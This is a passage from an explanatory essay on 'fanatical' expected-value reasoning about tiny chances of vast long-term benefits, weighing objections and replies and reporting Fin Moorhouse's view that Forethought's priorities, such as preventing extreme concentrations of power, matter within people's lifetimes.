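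Some people accept this arithmetic but refuse to act on it. A one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit lasting ten trillion years is worth 10,000 years in expectation, which is more than a certain 1,000 years of benefit. But anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly achieve nothing, and nobody can repeat it enough times for the results to average out. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that we should take such a gamble whenever the prize is large enough, however small the chance.

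There is also the practical objection that nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of shaping the far future from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and at the smaller chance the gamble is worth only ten years. The decision then depends on a guess that experience could not correct, and people who like a project can always imagine a slightly larger prize.

However, ignoring small chances has strange results. Suppose a million donors could each reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one in ten million. If they all ignored chances below one in a million, none would give, although together they could have reduced the risk by ten percentage points. It is also hard to say which chances are too small to count. Most people would let their chance of a benefit fall by 1% of its current value if the benefit doubled. Someone who starts with a guaranteed benefit and makes that trade 2,000 times ends up with a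 chance of about two in a billion.

These replies make a fixed cut-off hard to defend, but they don't answer the practical objection. Astronomers can estimate a small risk of an asteroid impact from the orbits and sizes of known objects. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the chance that a petition about hens affects the values of a civilisation in another galaxy, so it seems reasonable to give such an estimate much less weight.

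In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader worried that if a near-best future is as hard to reach as the series argues, aiming for one might mean accepting probable failure for a slim chance of a huge reward. Moorhouse was sympathetic, and replied that the plan with the highest expected value need not be the right one. His example of a bad long shot was massively centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving likely futures mostly call for the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

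Moorhouse added that longtermism rarely decides what he thinks Forethought should work on, because most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes. Those topics would be worth working on even if the chance of their effects lasting a million years were one in a trillion. Keeping a dictator from controlling the first superintelligent AI is clearly one of them. A rule for dividing up distant galaxies probably wouldn't matter enough within people's lifetimes, so anyone working on it has to defend acting on a small chance of very long-lasting effects.
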